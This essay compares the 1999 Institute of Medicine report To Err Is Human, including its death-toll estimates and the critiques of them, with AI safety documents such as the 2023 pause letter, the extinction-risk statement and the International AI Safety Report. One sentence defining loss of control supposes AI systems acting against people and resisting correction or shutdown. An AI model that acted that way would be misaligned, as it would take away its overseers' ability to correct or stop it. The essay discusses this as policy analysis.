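# Has AI safety had its To Err Is Human? Documents, incidents and the teaching of machine learning

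## What is being compared, and why does the 1999 report serve as the measure?

The Institute of Medicine released *To Err is Human* (2000), a report on deaths and injuries from medical error in the United States, on 29 November 1999; the 2000 date is that of the book edition. Its committee's headline estimate was that errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 patients in US hospitals each year. The committee reached that range by applying the rates measured in two samples of hospital stays to all US admissions. Even the lower number exceeded annual deaths from motor vehicle accidents (43,458), breast cancer (42,297) or AIDS (16,516). It exceeded road deaths by only 542, but readers could understand the comparison without training in epidemiology.

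The National Academies' press release, *Preventing Death and Injury From Medical Errors Requires Dramatic, System-Wide Changes* (1999), described the Institute as a private, nonprofit body that gave health policy advice under a congressional charter. The committee's nineteen members included a past president of the American Medical Association, the head of health services at Delta Air Lines and the director of a consumer group. Most were physicians or health executives, so the report's criticism of medicine came partly from within the profession.

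To Err Is Human directed that criticism at systems rather than individual doctors. In its own summary of the book, the Institute of Medicine described good people working in bad systems. One chapter illustrates the point with a heart operation. A nurse a few weeks into the job set up three infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a fixed rate. One was a slightly different model from those she knew. The anesthesiologist, late from another case, glanced at the pumps instead of checking them. Halfway through surgery, one pump let its drug flow freely, and the patient received an overdose but recovered. A hospital would typically have retrained the nurse. The Institute of Medicine committee argued that this would have left the pump's design, the crowded schedule and the lack of a standard checklist unchanged, so the same accident would probably happen again.

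The committee set a minimum goal of halving errors within five years. It asked Congress for a national patient safety center, with $30 to $35 million a year to start, and for mandatory reporting of deaths and serious injuries. Lower on its list, it asked professional societies to draw up a patient safety curriculum and urge those who set training and certification requirements to include it. The five-year goal was more ambitious than the committee realised. Donald Berwick, a leading committee member, later admitted that "we didn't understand the massive power of habits". *December 1994*, Millenson's essay on the press and medical error, quotes the remark from a 2015 symposium. The report is a useful measure of how a document can bring a subject to a profession's attention, but a poor measure of how fast the profession then gets safer.

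### Focusing events and focusing documents

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* for an occurrence that pushes a neglected problem in front of officials. He argued that statistics seldom win attention unaided and that a problem needs a push, which may come from a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, gives the narrower definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms an identifiable place or community, or shows that such harm is possible, and the public and policymakers hear of it at almost the same moment. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke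 a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings seize attention and often change no policy.

A report does not fit that definition, because its publication harms no one. In Kingdon's scheme a death toll is an "indicator", a statistic that usually needs something else to draw attention to the problem. But DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp line between indicators and events. When case numbers climb within months, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, they can force a problem onto the agenda much as a disaster would. Medicine particularly needed an indicator that could do this, because medical accidents, unlike plane crashes, harm one patient at a time and rarely make the news. *To Err Is Human* (2016), an entry on PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, likened the estimated toll to a jumbo jet crashing every day. The 1999 report combined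 a year of scattered deaths into one number, which the country heard in one evening.

The publicity for the report was planned, though its timing was partly accidental. *When the IOM Speaks* (Leape, 2021), a memoir chapter by the committee's expert on patient safety, describes a workshop at which journalists told the committee to keep the message simple and to offer a victim and a villain. The villain would be a defective health care system. The Institute also hired a public relations firm, according to Millenson. Staff gave the press advance copies under an embargo until 1 December, but a television network broke it two days early and the other networks ran the story the same night. Viewers remembered the number 98,000. Congress scheduled hearings within days. President Clinton formed a task force, and when it reported sixty days later, he told all federal health agencies to carry out the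 Institute's recommendations. In a later survey, 51% of Americans were aware of the report.

Leape called this "an unprecedented act of agenda setting". He was a spokesman for the report and had done much of the underlying research, so his judgement of its importance should be discounted somewhat, but the hearings and the task force are evidence that doesn't depend on his judgement. He also concedes that the sceptics may be right to credit a slow news day. Leape and his colleagues had already published the New York study behind the 98,000 figure in 1991, and were disappointed by the lack of reaction. This is better evidence that the report itself had an effect, because in 1999 a prestigious institution issued the same findings, along with a comparison to road deaths and a list of demands.

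Press coverage had also prepared the public for the report's numbers. Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the *Boston Globe*, died in December 1994, apparently of breast cancer. The following March the *Globe* revealed that a mistaken overdose of chemotherapy had killed her at a renowned Harvard-affiliated hospital. Millenson credits her story, and the flurry of similar ones that followed, with giving the report's numbers their force. On his account, the report's effect depended on those events as well as on its numbers.

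A focusing document is a report or statement that has the same effect as a focusing event. *To Err Is Human* was one, and so was *A Nation at Risk*, a 1983 federal report on the state of American schools. The day after its release, *A Nation at Risk* drew more than 400 requests for copies in one hour. By 1984, the fifty states had set up more than 250 task forces to study education, according to AFT's *Escaping the Shadow*.

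### The AI candidates

Four candidates for a similar role in AI safety come up most readily, three of them documents and one a class of events.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The pause was to be used to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to its web page.

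Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not call for any particular measure. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to a preamble, it was meant to help "open up discussion" of severe risks that people found hard to voice.

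The *International AI Safety Report* is much closer in form to the Institute of Medicine's work. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 mandated the series, and Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), reviews the existing science of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots and agents. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel included nominees of 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The edition makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), but it does give advice on managing risk. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights the report's call for layering several methods, including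 incident reporting.

Publicized AI incidents are the remaining candidate, and the only one that could be a focusing event in Birkland's sense. They are press-reported cases in which an AI system did harm, or seemed to, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or police arresting the wrong person after a faulty face-recognition match. Incidents have no author and no list of demands. Victims, lawyers, journalists and officials give them their meaning afterwards.

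| Candidate | Date | Issuer | Kind | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Open letter | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction-risk statement | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | One-sentence statement | Global priority for reducing extinction risk; no specific measure |
| International AI Safety Report | Second edition 3 February 2026 | Expert group under a mandate from governments | Review of scientific evidence | No specific policy; advice on managing risk |
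| Publicized AI incidents | Various | None | Events | Nothing in themselves |

### AI safety and the machine learning course

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing AI systems from doing harm. People disagree about which harms the term covers. Some already occur, such as discriminatory decisions, false information, fraud and accidents with automated machines. The most extreme is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests; some researchers think this could end in human extinction. Much of the technical work lies between these extremes and includes making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, detecting misuse, and alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intended. The pause letter covered most of this range in a few lines, from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".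 The extinction-risk statement named only extinction, though its press release also acknowledged harms that people already felt.

The breadth of AI safety makes comparison with medicine awkward. The Institute of Medicine could define safety as freedom from accidental injury, and the injured person was a patient with a hospital record. The harms in AI safety include wrongful arrests, fraud and hypothetical catastrophes, which have no common unit and so can't be added into a total.

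Machine learning is the branch of AI in which engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing out rules, and nearly all current AI comes from it. A standard first course begins with supervised learning. Students take *n* examples, each an input *x* with a correct answer *y*, and look for the settings θ of a function *f* that make the average loss as small as possible:

average loss = (1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

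Here *L* is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Students learn gradient descent, which lowers the average through many small adjustments to θ. They learn why a model can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, and how to detect this by testing the model on examples held back from training. Linear models, decision trees, neural networks and methods for finding clusters usually fill most of the remaining weeks. Later courses, many of them optional, cover language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

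Machine learning students do learn to measure error, but in a very different sense from the medical one. A classifier's error rate is the share of held-back examples it gets wrong, regardless of whether a wrong answer hurt anyone. The Institute of Medicine defined error as carrying out a plan wrongly or using the wrong plan, and it counted the resulting deaths.

A degree can cover safety in a lecture, in an elective or as part of a required course, which every student must pass. An elective mostly reaches students who already care about its subject. In some professions, an accreditor, whose approval a school or degree needs, can require schools to teach a subject to everyone. Machine learning's textbook authors have a less formal influence. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard text on AI, signed the extinction-risk statement, as did two co-authors of the standard text on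 deep learning and one co-author of the standard text on reinforcement learning.

### Two questions

Did any of the four candidates measure harm credibly? And did any of them change what machine learning students are required to learn?

A credible measure needs a denominator and attribution as well as a list of bad outcomes. The denominator is the number of people, uses or hours at risk, which is needed to turn a count into a rate. Attribution is the judgement that the AI system or the medical care caused harm that would not otherwise have happened. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a patient who dies of pneumonia after surgery. The death is an adverse event if the care, rather than the underlying illness, caused the pneumonia. If a review then traces the infection to poor hand washing, the death is a preventable adverse event, meaning one attributable to error. Another reviewer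 could dispute the judgement made at each step.

Whether a candidate was right is a separate question. A forecast of catastrophe may be correct even if nobody has yet died from what it predicts. A number can also be influential while experts dispute it. PSNet judged that the 1999 report had been essential in putting medical mistakes on the public and professional agenda "whether one believes these numbers or not".

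A change in policy is also separate from a change in teaching. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not show that policymakers learned anything from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programs. A law is even weaker evidence that teaching has changed, because university departments decide most of what a machine learning degree requires. They can add a safety requirement without a new law, or leave safety out even after several laws have passed. Laws and public opinion can still lead to changes in courses, since a legislature can fund teaching posts and an accreditor can respond to public pressure.

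## How did To Err Is Human arrive at its number, and did the number hold up?

The two samples behind the Institute of Medicine's range came from earlier studies in which physicians searched hospital records for adverse events. The larger one, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, covered New York State in 1984. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Studdert, Brennan and Thomas, 2000) describes its method. The team drew about 30,000 records at random from a representative set of hospitals. Nurses and records analysts screened them for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room. Physicians then read the flagged records and counted only adverse events that had prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They rated their confidence that care was the cause from 1 (little or no evidence) to 6 (virtually certain), and counted events that scored 4 ("more likely than not")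 or higher.

The work took more than 200 reviewers and cost about $4.7 million in year-2000 dollars. A second team used much the same method on about 15,000 records from Colorado and Utah in 1992.

### From two samples to a national toll

The committee did not print its calculation, but chapter 2 of its report gives the rates needed to attempt a reconstruction. Each row below is a share of the row above it.

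| Step | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7%, or 1,243,000 | 2.9%, or 974,000 |
| Adverse events that ended in death | 13.6%, or 169,000 | 6.6%, or 64,000 |
| Deaths counted as preventable | 58%, or 98,000 | 53%, or 34,000 |
| Figure the committee published | 98,000 | 44,000 |

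The New York column gives the published figure. Its last step assumes that fatal adverse events were preventable as often as the others, which is not obvious. A rough check suggests that this assumption made little difference to the result. Negligence accounted for 27.6% of New York's adverse events, and about one in four of the negligent events ended in death, which scales up to some 86,000 deaths nationally. Leape wrote in his 2000 reply to critics, *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, that negligent deaths made up 88% of the deaths the study attributed to error. That implies a total of about 97,000, close to the published figure.

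The Colorado and Utah column comes out 10,000 short of 44,000. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. The calculation may have used the wrong adverse-event rate. The summary that opens the chapter swaps the two rates, giving 2.9% for New York and 3.7% for Colorado and Utah, although the body of the chapter has them right. Using 3.7% for Colorado and Utah gives about 43,500. Alternatively, the correct rate would give 44,000 if 8.5% of *preventable* adverse events had been fatal, instead of the 6.6% for all adverse events. That is plausible, since about one in eleven negligent events in those states ended in death.

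The gap matters because the committee's best-known comparison depended on the lower figure. At 34,000, medical error would have killed fewer Americans than road accidents or breast cancer, and only the comparison with AIDS would have been true at both ends of the range.

Harold Sox, a physician who had chaired several Institute committees, tried to trace the figures with Steven Woloshin. In *How many deaths are due to medical error*, Sox and Woloshin (2000) found good support for the adverse-event rates, less for the claim that about half of the events were preventable, and least for the death toll. They called the methods behind the 98,000 figure "highly subjective" and those behind the 44,000 figure unknown. In an interview for Relias Media's *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report*, Sox said that anyone who issues such inflammatory numbers has "an absolute obligation to document" them.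 He also said that even 4,400 deaths would be too many, and that he agreed with the report's case for fixing systems.

Both ends of the range also rest on few counted deaths. The Doctors Company's *Institute of Medicine Report* (2000), a response from a malpractice insurer with an interest in the matter, put the number of deaths behind the 98,000 estimate at 180. For the low end, the Colorado and Utah reviewers found 459 adverse events, of which 6.6%, or about 30, were fatal. With so few deaths, chance alone could move the result by a third in either direction.

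### The objections and the replies

According to Leape, nobody had seriously challenged the New York death figures in the nine years before the Institute publicised them. In July 2000, Clement McDonald, Michael Weiner and Siu Hui of Indiana University published a critique of them in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal.

They objected that the New York study had no control group. Hospital patients are often very ill, and some of those who suffered an adverse event and died would have died anyway. Working out how many deaths the events caused requires the death rate among equally sick patients who had no adverse event. They argued, in a passage quoted in the trade-press article *IOM error report called exaggerated, inaccurate*, that blaming adverse events for all the deaths in the 13.6% amounts to claiming that nobody in such a comparison group would have died. They also disliked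 the comparison with road deaths, because patients face a high risk of death before they enter the hospital, whereas drivers "survive their ride if collisions are avoided" (quoted in *Killer Care*, Lieber's 2015 book on medical error).

McDonald's team used the patients whose records had been flagged for physician review as a substitute for the missing control group. Leape replied in the same issue that this could not work, because the screeners flagged records for things that had already gone wrong, including death. If death had been the only warning sign, every patient in the "control group" would have been dead. Many gravely ill patients whose treatment went smoothly never entered the group.

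His reply rules out that particular control group, but some control group is still needed. Leape conceded that the number of excess deaths could not be calculated from the New York data, and that reviewers who know a patient died tend to find a cause in the care. He offered instead his own unpublished assessment of the deaths attributed to negligence. He judged that the error had tipped the balance in a severely ill patient in 14% of them and had been a major factor in the other 86%. In one of the latter, a patient with signs of a blocked intestine went untreated for more than a day and died of infection after it burst. The New York investigators had been more cautious in their 1993 book. The Doctors Company quotes them as warning "against too quick a comparison of such fatality figures", because many of the patients would have died within months, days or perhaps hours even without the mishap.

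Troyen Brennan's doubts carried particular weight because he had been an investigator on both studies. According to PSNet's summary of his article, *The Institute of Medicine report on medical errors* (Brennan, 2000), he thought the extrapolated figures were inflated and said the same data could be used to argue that hospitals had become safer, since the later study found a lower death rate. The Institute's committee had listed changes over time, differences between the states' patients and differences between their health systems as possible reasons for the gap. One study in each place is not enough to separate these explanations.

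Brennan also wrote that the physicians in the two studies had never judged whether errors caused the injuries. He seems to have been wrong. Richardson, Bisgard and Berwick (2000), all members of the committee, pointed to a companion paper from the New York study, in which reviewers had to say whether each adverse event could have come from a "reasonably avoidable error". But Sox and Woloshin noted that nobody had formally tested whether two reviewers would give the same answer.

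Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested it in a 2001 study of patients who died in seven veterans' hospitals. Fourteen internists wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors* (2001). Many records therefore had several reviewers, and the study's subtitle described preventability as "in the eye of the reviewer". Reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths but would "probably or definitely" have prevented only 6%, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*.

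Disagreement of this kind makes the estimate less precise and, when preventable deaths are rare, tends to inflate it. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 deaths were truly preventable and that a reviewer errs in 5% of cases, in either direction. The reviewer will miss one or two of the 30 but wrongly flag about 48 of the other 970, reporting about 77 preventable deaths in total. The New York team guarded against this by requiring two reviewers to agree, though several more readings per record would work better.

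Hayward and Hofer also asked how long the patients would otherwise have lived. They estimated that with optimal care, only 0.5% of those who died would have lived at least three months in good cognitive health. Newspapers turned the percentages into a new national toll of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths.

Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really*, argued that elderly veterans do not represent the country's patients and that the 0.5% came from guesses about how long seven people (6% of 111) might have lived. He also thought it indefensible to treat an error as less important because the patient was near death. He pointed out that the 6% was close to the 8% of hospital deaths that the New York study had found preventable, and suggested that a fair headline would have said the new study confirmed the high estimate.

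Leape is right about prevention, because a nurse who misreads a pump could make the same mistake with the next patient, who may have decades to live. But Hayward and Hofer's question is the right one for the comparison with car crashes, since people killed on the road usually lose many years of life. If most patients in the Institute's count lost only weeks, comparing the two totals misled readers, even if both were correct.

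### Where the number stands now

The most widely quoted later figure is much higher. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel put deaths from medical error in US hospitals at 251,454 a year, which would make it the country's third leading cause of death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) showed in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that the evidence for this figure was weak. Makary and Daniel had taken the plain average of four earlier estimates. Three of those came from samples containing 12, 14 and 9 deaths, and the studies stated no method for deciding whether an error had caused a death or merely preceded it. The fourth, from a company that sells hospital ratings, implied that over half of all deaths in US hospitals were preventable. One of the samples consisted of Medicare patients, most of them over 65, yet Makary and Daniel applied the average to all admissions, the most common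 of which are for childbirth.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods preferred studies that start from deaths. Reviewers examine a series of hospital deaths and judge whether better care would probably have prevented each one. In the largest such study they cited, reviewers judged 3.6% of the deaths probably preventable. At that rate, the roughly 700,000 hospital deaths a year in the United States would include about 25,000 preventable ones.

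Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues then pooled eight studies of this type, covering 12,503 deaths, in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020). They estimated that 3.1% of hospital deaths were preventable, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 4.1%. That rate implies about 22,165 preventable deaths a year in the United States, including about 7,150 among patients expected to live longer than three months. Rodwin told Medical Xpress (2020) that statements likening the toll to a daily jumbo jet crash were "clearly exaggerated".

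The Institute's lower figure was about twice this estimate, and its upper figure was more than four times as high. All eight studies were European or Canadian, so the American total is again an extrapolation. Part of the gap may also reflect real improvement since 1984, when the New York patients left hospital. Even so, 22,000 is the better-founded number, because the reviewers judged the deaths directly instead of inferring them from injuries.

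Later estimates of the injury rate, by contrast, are higher. Bates, Lee and Mossburg (2025), in *Are We Safer Today*, describe a recent study that searched electronic records for signs of harm, such as a drug that doctors give mainly to reverse an overdose. The study found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions, compared with 3.7% in New York, and reviewers judged 22.7% of the events preventable. Bates and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, because the newer method catches far more, including minor harm. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 590 million admissions that put the rate at 8.6 per 100 admissions, with just over half of the events preventable. The committee's claim that hospitals often injure patients, and could avoid much of that harm, has therefore held up well, but its estimate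 of deaths has not.

### Why 1999 and not 1991?

The Harvard team published the New York results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 1991. National newspapers covered them on 7 February, but on inside pages (B4 in the *New York Times* and C3 in the *Chicago Tribune*, according to the references in Studdert and colleagues). The study received a "brief flurry of attention", in Lieber's words, and then dropped from sight. Eight years later the same data, with those from Colorado and Utah added, led to hearings and a presidential task force, which makes this comparison the closest thing the subject offers to a natural experiment.

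Lieber suggests that the 1991 study made little impact because it gave no national death toll. It reported only that 3.7% of New York's patients had suffered an adverse event. This cannot be the whole explanation, because an estimate based on the same data, that medical injury contributed to as many as 180,000 US deaths a year, was in print by the mid-1990s. That estimate was almost twice the Institute's upper figure, since it included deaths that no one could have prevented, but it drew far less response than the Institute's report did in 1999.

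People had also tried familiar comparisons before the Institute's report. Lieber writes that in 1997, two years before the hearings that followed the report, Leape asked a House subcommittee why the chance of dying from an accident was one in 200 on entering a hospital and one in two million on boarding a plane. His comparison is at least as striking as the one with road deaths.

The issuer is a better candidate. Harvard and the *New England Journal* also had prestige, but a journal article mainly reaches physicians, while the Institute existed to advise the government on health. An earlier episode in California suggests that independence matters as well as prestige. In the 1970s the state's medical and hospital associations wanted to understand the rise in malpractice claims, so they commissioned a review of nearly 21,000 records. It found that care had injured about 4.6% of patients, which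 implied that injuries far outnumbered lawsuits. According to Studdert and colleagues, the associations shelved the review, and its findings appeared only in an in-house document and a brief technical summary. In *IOM and Public Disclosure of the Error Problem*, Saks and Landsman (2021) see the 1999 report as the end of this history, when the researchers took the findings to the public after two decades in which the industry did not act on them.

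The two publications also differed in what they offered to do about the problem. The New York investigators had set out to learn how often care injured patients, how many of the injuries led to lawsuits, and what they cost. A legislator who read the results would have seen a malpractice problem, which doctors and lawyers had long quarreled over. The Institute's committee presented a safety problem with a list of measures, which gave a hospital director who accepted the death toll something to do about it. The committee could also point to anesthesia, where such measures seemed to have worked. According to chapter 2 of the Institute of Medicine report, deaths from anesthesia had fallen from two per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000, through better monitoring, practice guidelines and other changes to the system.

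Between 1991 and 1999 the press had also covered Betsy Lehman's death and others like it, and the Institute had hired publicists, so we cannot tell from one pair of publications which difference was decisive. The pair does show that a careful measurement in a leading journal was not enough, and that a large national number and a vivid comparison, each offered on its own, had not been enough either.

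### What the AI candidates have to match

The 1999 report succeeded even though its number was not accurate to within a factor of two. Critics could test the number because the underlying studies had published their samples, definitions and rates. They accepted that the patients had died but disputed how many of the deaths error had caused. A document about AI could also succeed despite a dispute over its number if it rested on the same kind of evidence.

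Six features follow from this history. The first four make a measure of harm credible, and the last two give a profession reason to act on it.

| Feature | What a document needs | How the 1999 report fared |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | Deaths or injuries that have occurred | Had it: patients treated in 1984 and 1992 |
| Denominator | A known number of people, uses or hours at risk | Had it: random samples of hospital records, a basis that voluntary incident reports lack |
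| Attribution | Grounds for thinking the harm would not have happened otherwise | Partly: physicians judged causes, without a comparison group |
| Preventability | Grounds for thinking that better practice would have avoided the harm | Partly: physicians judged this too, and later work showed how far such judgements can differ |
| Independent issuer | A respected body with no stake in the size of the number | Mostly: the Institute was independent, but Leape had helped to produce the New York data |
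| Available remedies | Measures that people in the field can adopt, with some evidence that they work | Had them in anesthesia; many of the others were still proposals |

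## What did the 2023 pause letter and extinction-risk statement claim, and what followed?

Neither 2023 text gives a count of people whom AI has harmed. Their organisers relied on the signatories' reputations, and much of what they warned about had not happened yet.

### What the two texts contain

The pause letter put the burden of proof on developers. The Future of Life Institute argued that they should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that shared protocols should make those systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". On this view, nobody has to show that GPT-4 injured anyone before asking developers to stop. The Institute also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling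 for a Pause* (2023) added that the halt would not affect AI research in general or systems already on the market.

The Institute cited twelve works for the letter's opening claim, that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". Four are books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and most of the papers are arguments about how AI could cause harm. One is an early forecast of how language models might affect jobs. The letter raises the harms only as questions and gives no number of victims or rate of harm.

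More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the pause letter in March 2023, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Goudarzi, 2023). PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Institute did not verify every name at first and that some signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Sources also differ on the total. *Why They're Worried*, by the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023), puts it at more than 50,000 within two months, but the letter's own page gives 31,810. One guess is that the Institute removed names it could not verify.

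The extinction-risk statement is 22 words long. According to Goudarzi, more than 350 people had signed it on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Besides computer scientists and laboratory heads, they included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement cites no evidence. The only statistic in the press release comes from a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, which measures fear of AI rather than the danger itself. To support the claim of danger, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, offered analogies with the atomic bomb and with COVID-19, which few people had expected.

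### What a signature is evidence of

A signature shows that a named person publicly endorsed a text. When many experts sign, an outsider has some reason to take the concern seriously, since the experts may understand things the outsider does not. But the outsider still cannot check their reasoning. Critics of the 1999 death toll could go back to the hospital studies and point to a weak step, whereas someone who doubts the extinction-risk statement can only ask who signed it and why. This helps explain why so much of the argument over both texts was about the signatories.

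Signing a long text may not even show agreement with it. For a course paper, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, officials or the public. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, who signed for that reason. The sample is small and leans towards MIT, so it does not show what share of all signatories agreed with the letter, but it does make the number of signatures a poor measure of support for a pause.

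The Center for AI Safety avoided much of this problem by writing a single sentence of 22 words. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a short text could unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. A signature on that sentence is better evidence of what the signatory believes than a signature on the longer pause letter, but the sentence leaves out how or when extinction would come about and how likely it is. Surveys of researchers have tried to estimate that likelihood.

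The extinction-risk statement was also so brief that readers who accepted it, including professors, had no measure to adopt. The organisers of both texts asked nothing of university courses. The Center's defence is that the statement had another purpose. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the Center hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. The statement did not need to prove the danger to serve that purpose, but anyone who cites it as proof is misusing it.

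### Present harms and private interests

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers it had cited in support. The first work in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the researchers replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* similarly argues that misinformation, lost work and safety are real concerns,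 but not in the form the letter presented them.

The complaint has two parts. The first is that talk of extinction makes people care less about harm that is already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this and found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The second is that governments and funders have limited time and money, so one subject displaces another even if the public can worry about both. The experiment cannot settle this, and the review treats it as an open question.

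*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds weak steps in critics' arguments, including the argument that extinction talk creates hype and investment, which then draw attention from real harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did raise investment, critics would still have to show that the investment made people neglect present harms. The analysis does concede that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms.

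The critics have a stronger point about measurement. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* says regulators need "grounded science that investigates real harms", and lists wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography among them. Somebody could count these harms, whereas nobody can count deaths from a future loss of control. But listing harms does not measure them. Someone could write a report on these harms like the Institute of Medicine's, though nobody in this dispute had done so.

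Critics also questioned the signatories' interests. Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly restrain OpenAI and give its competitors, some of whose staff had signed, time to catch up. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms. His foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer. The extinction-risk statement raised the opposite worry, because the heads of the leading laboratories had signed it. On the day it appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Meredith Whittaker asked why developers who feared their own products did not pause, a question Cheung (2024) takes up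 in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, gave Struckman and Kupiec one answer, which was that no company trusts the others to stop too.

None of this refutes either text, because people with something to gain can still be right, and experts outside the industry also signed. But interests matter more here than they did in 1999, because the laboratory heads offered only their judgement, and a reader who distrusts them has little else to rely on.

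### What followed in 2023

Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call for a pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) put it. One signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed thought companies had slowed down a little, but admitted that nobody could know.

Governments responded, most visibly in Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the change in British policy. In March 2023 the government wrote in a white paper that it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on the large models behind products like ChatGPT. A new £100 million taskforce was meant to build British capability and spread the use of safe models. Damian Collins, a Conservative member of Parliament, cited the pause letter in a debate and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In June Prime Minister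 Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. His government also refocused the taskforce on safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, to lead it.

When the extinction-risk statement came out, Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Five months later Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted it in full. He said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers gave such a warning, though he also told people not to lose sleep over it. He then announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body to test new models, and proposed an expert panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to report on the state of AI science. That proposal led to the *International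 AI Safety Report*, so the statement helped to produce another candidate for the role of *To Err Is Human*.

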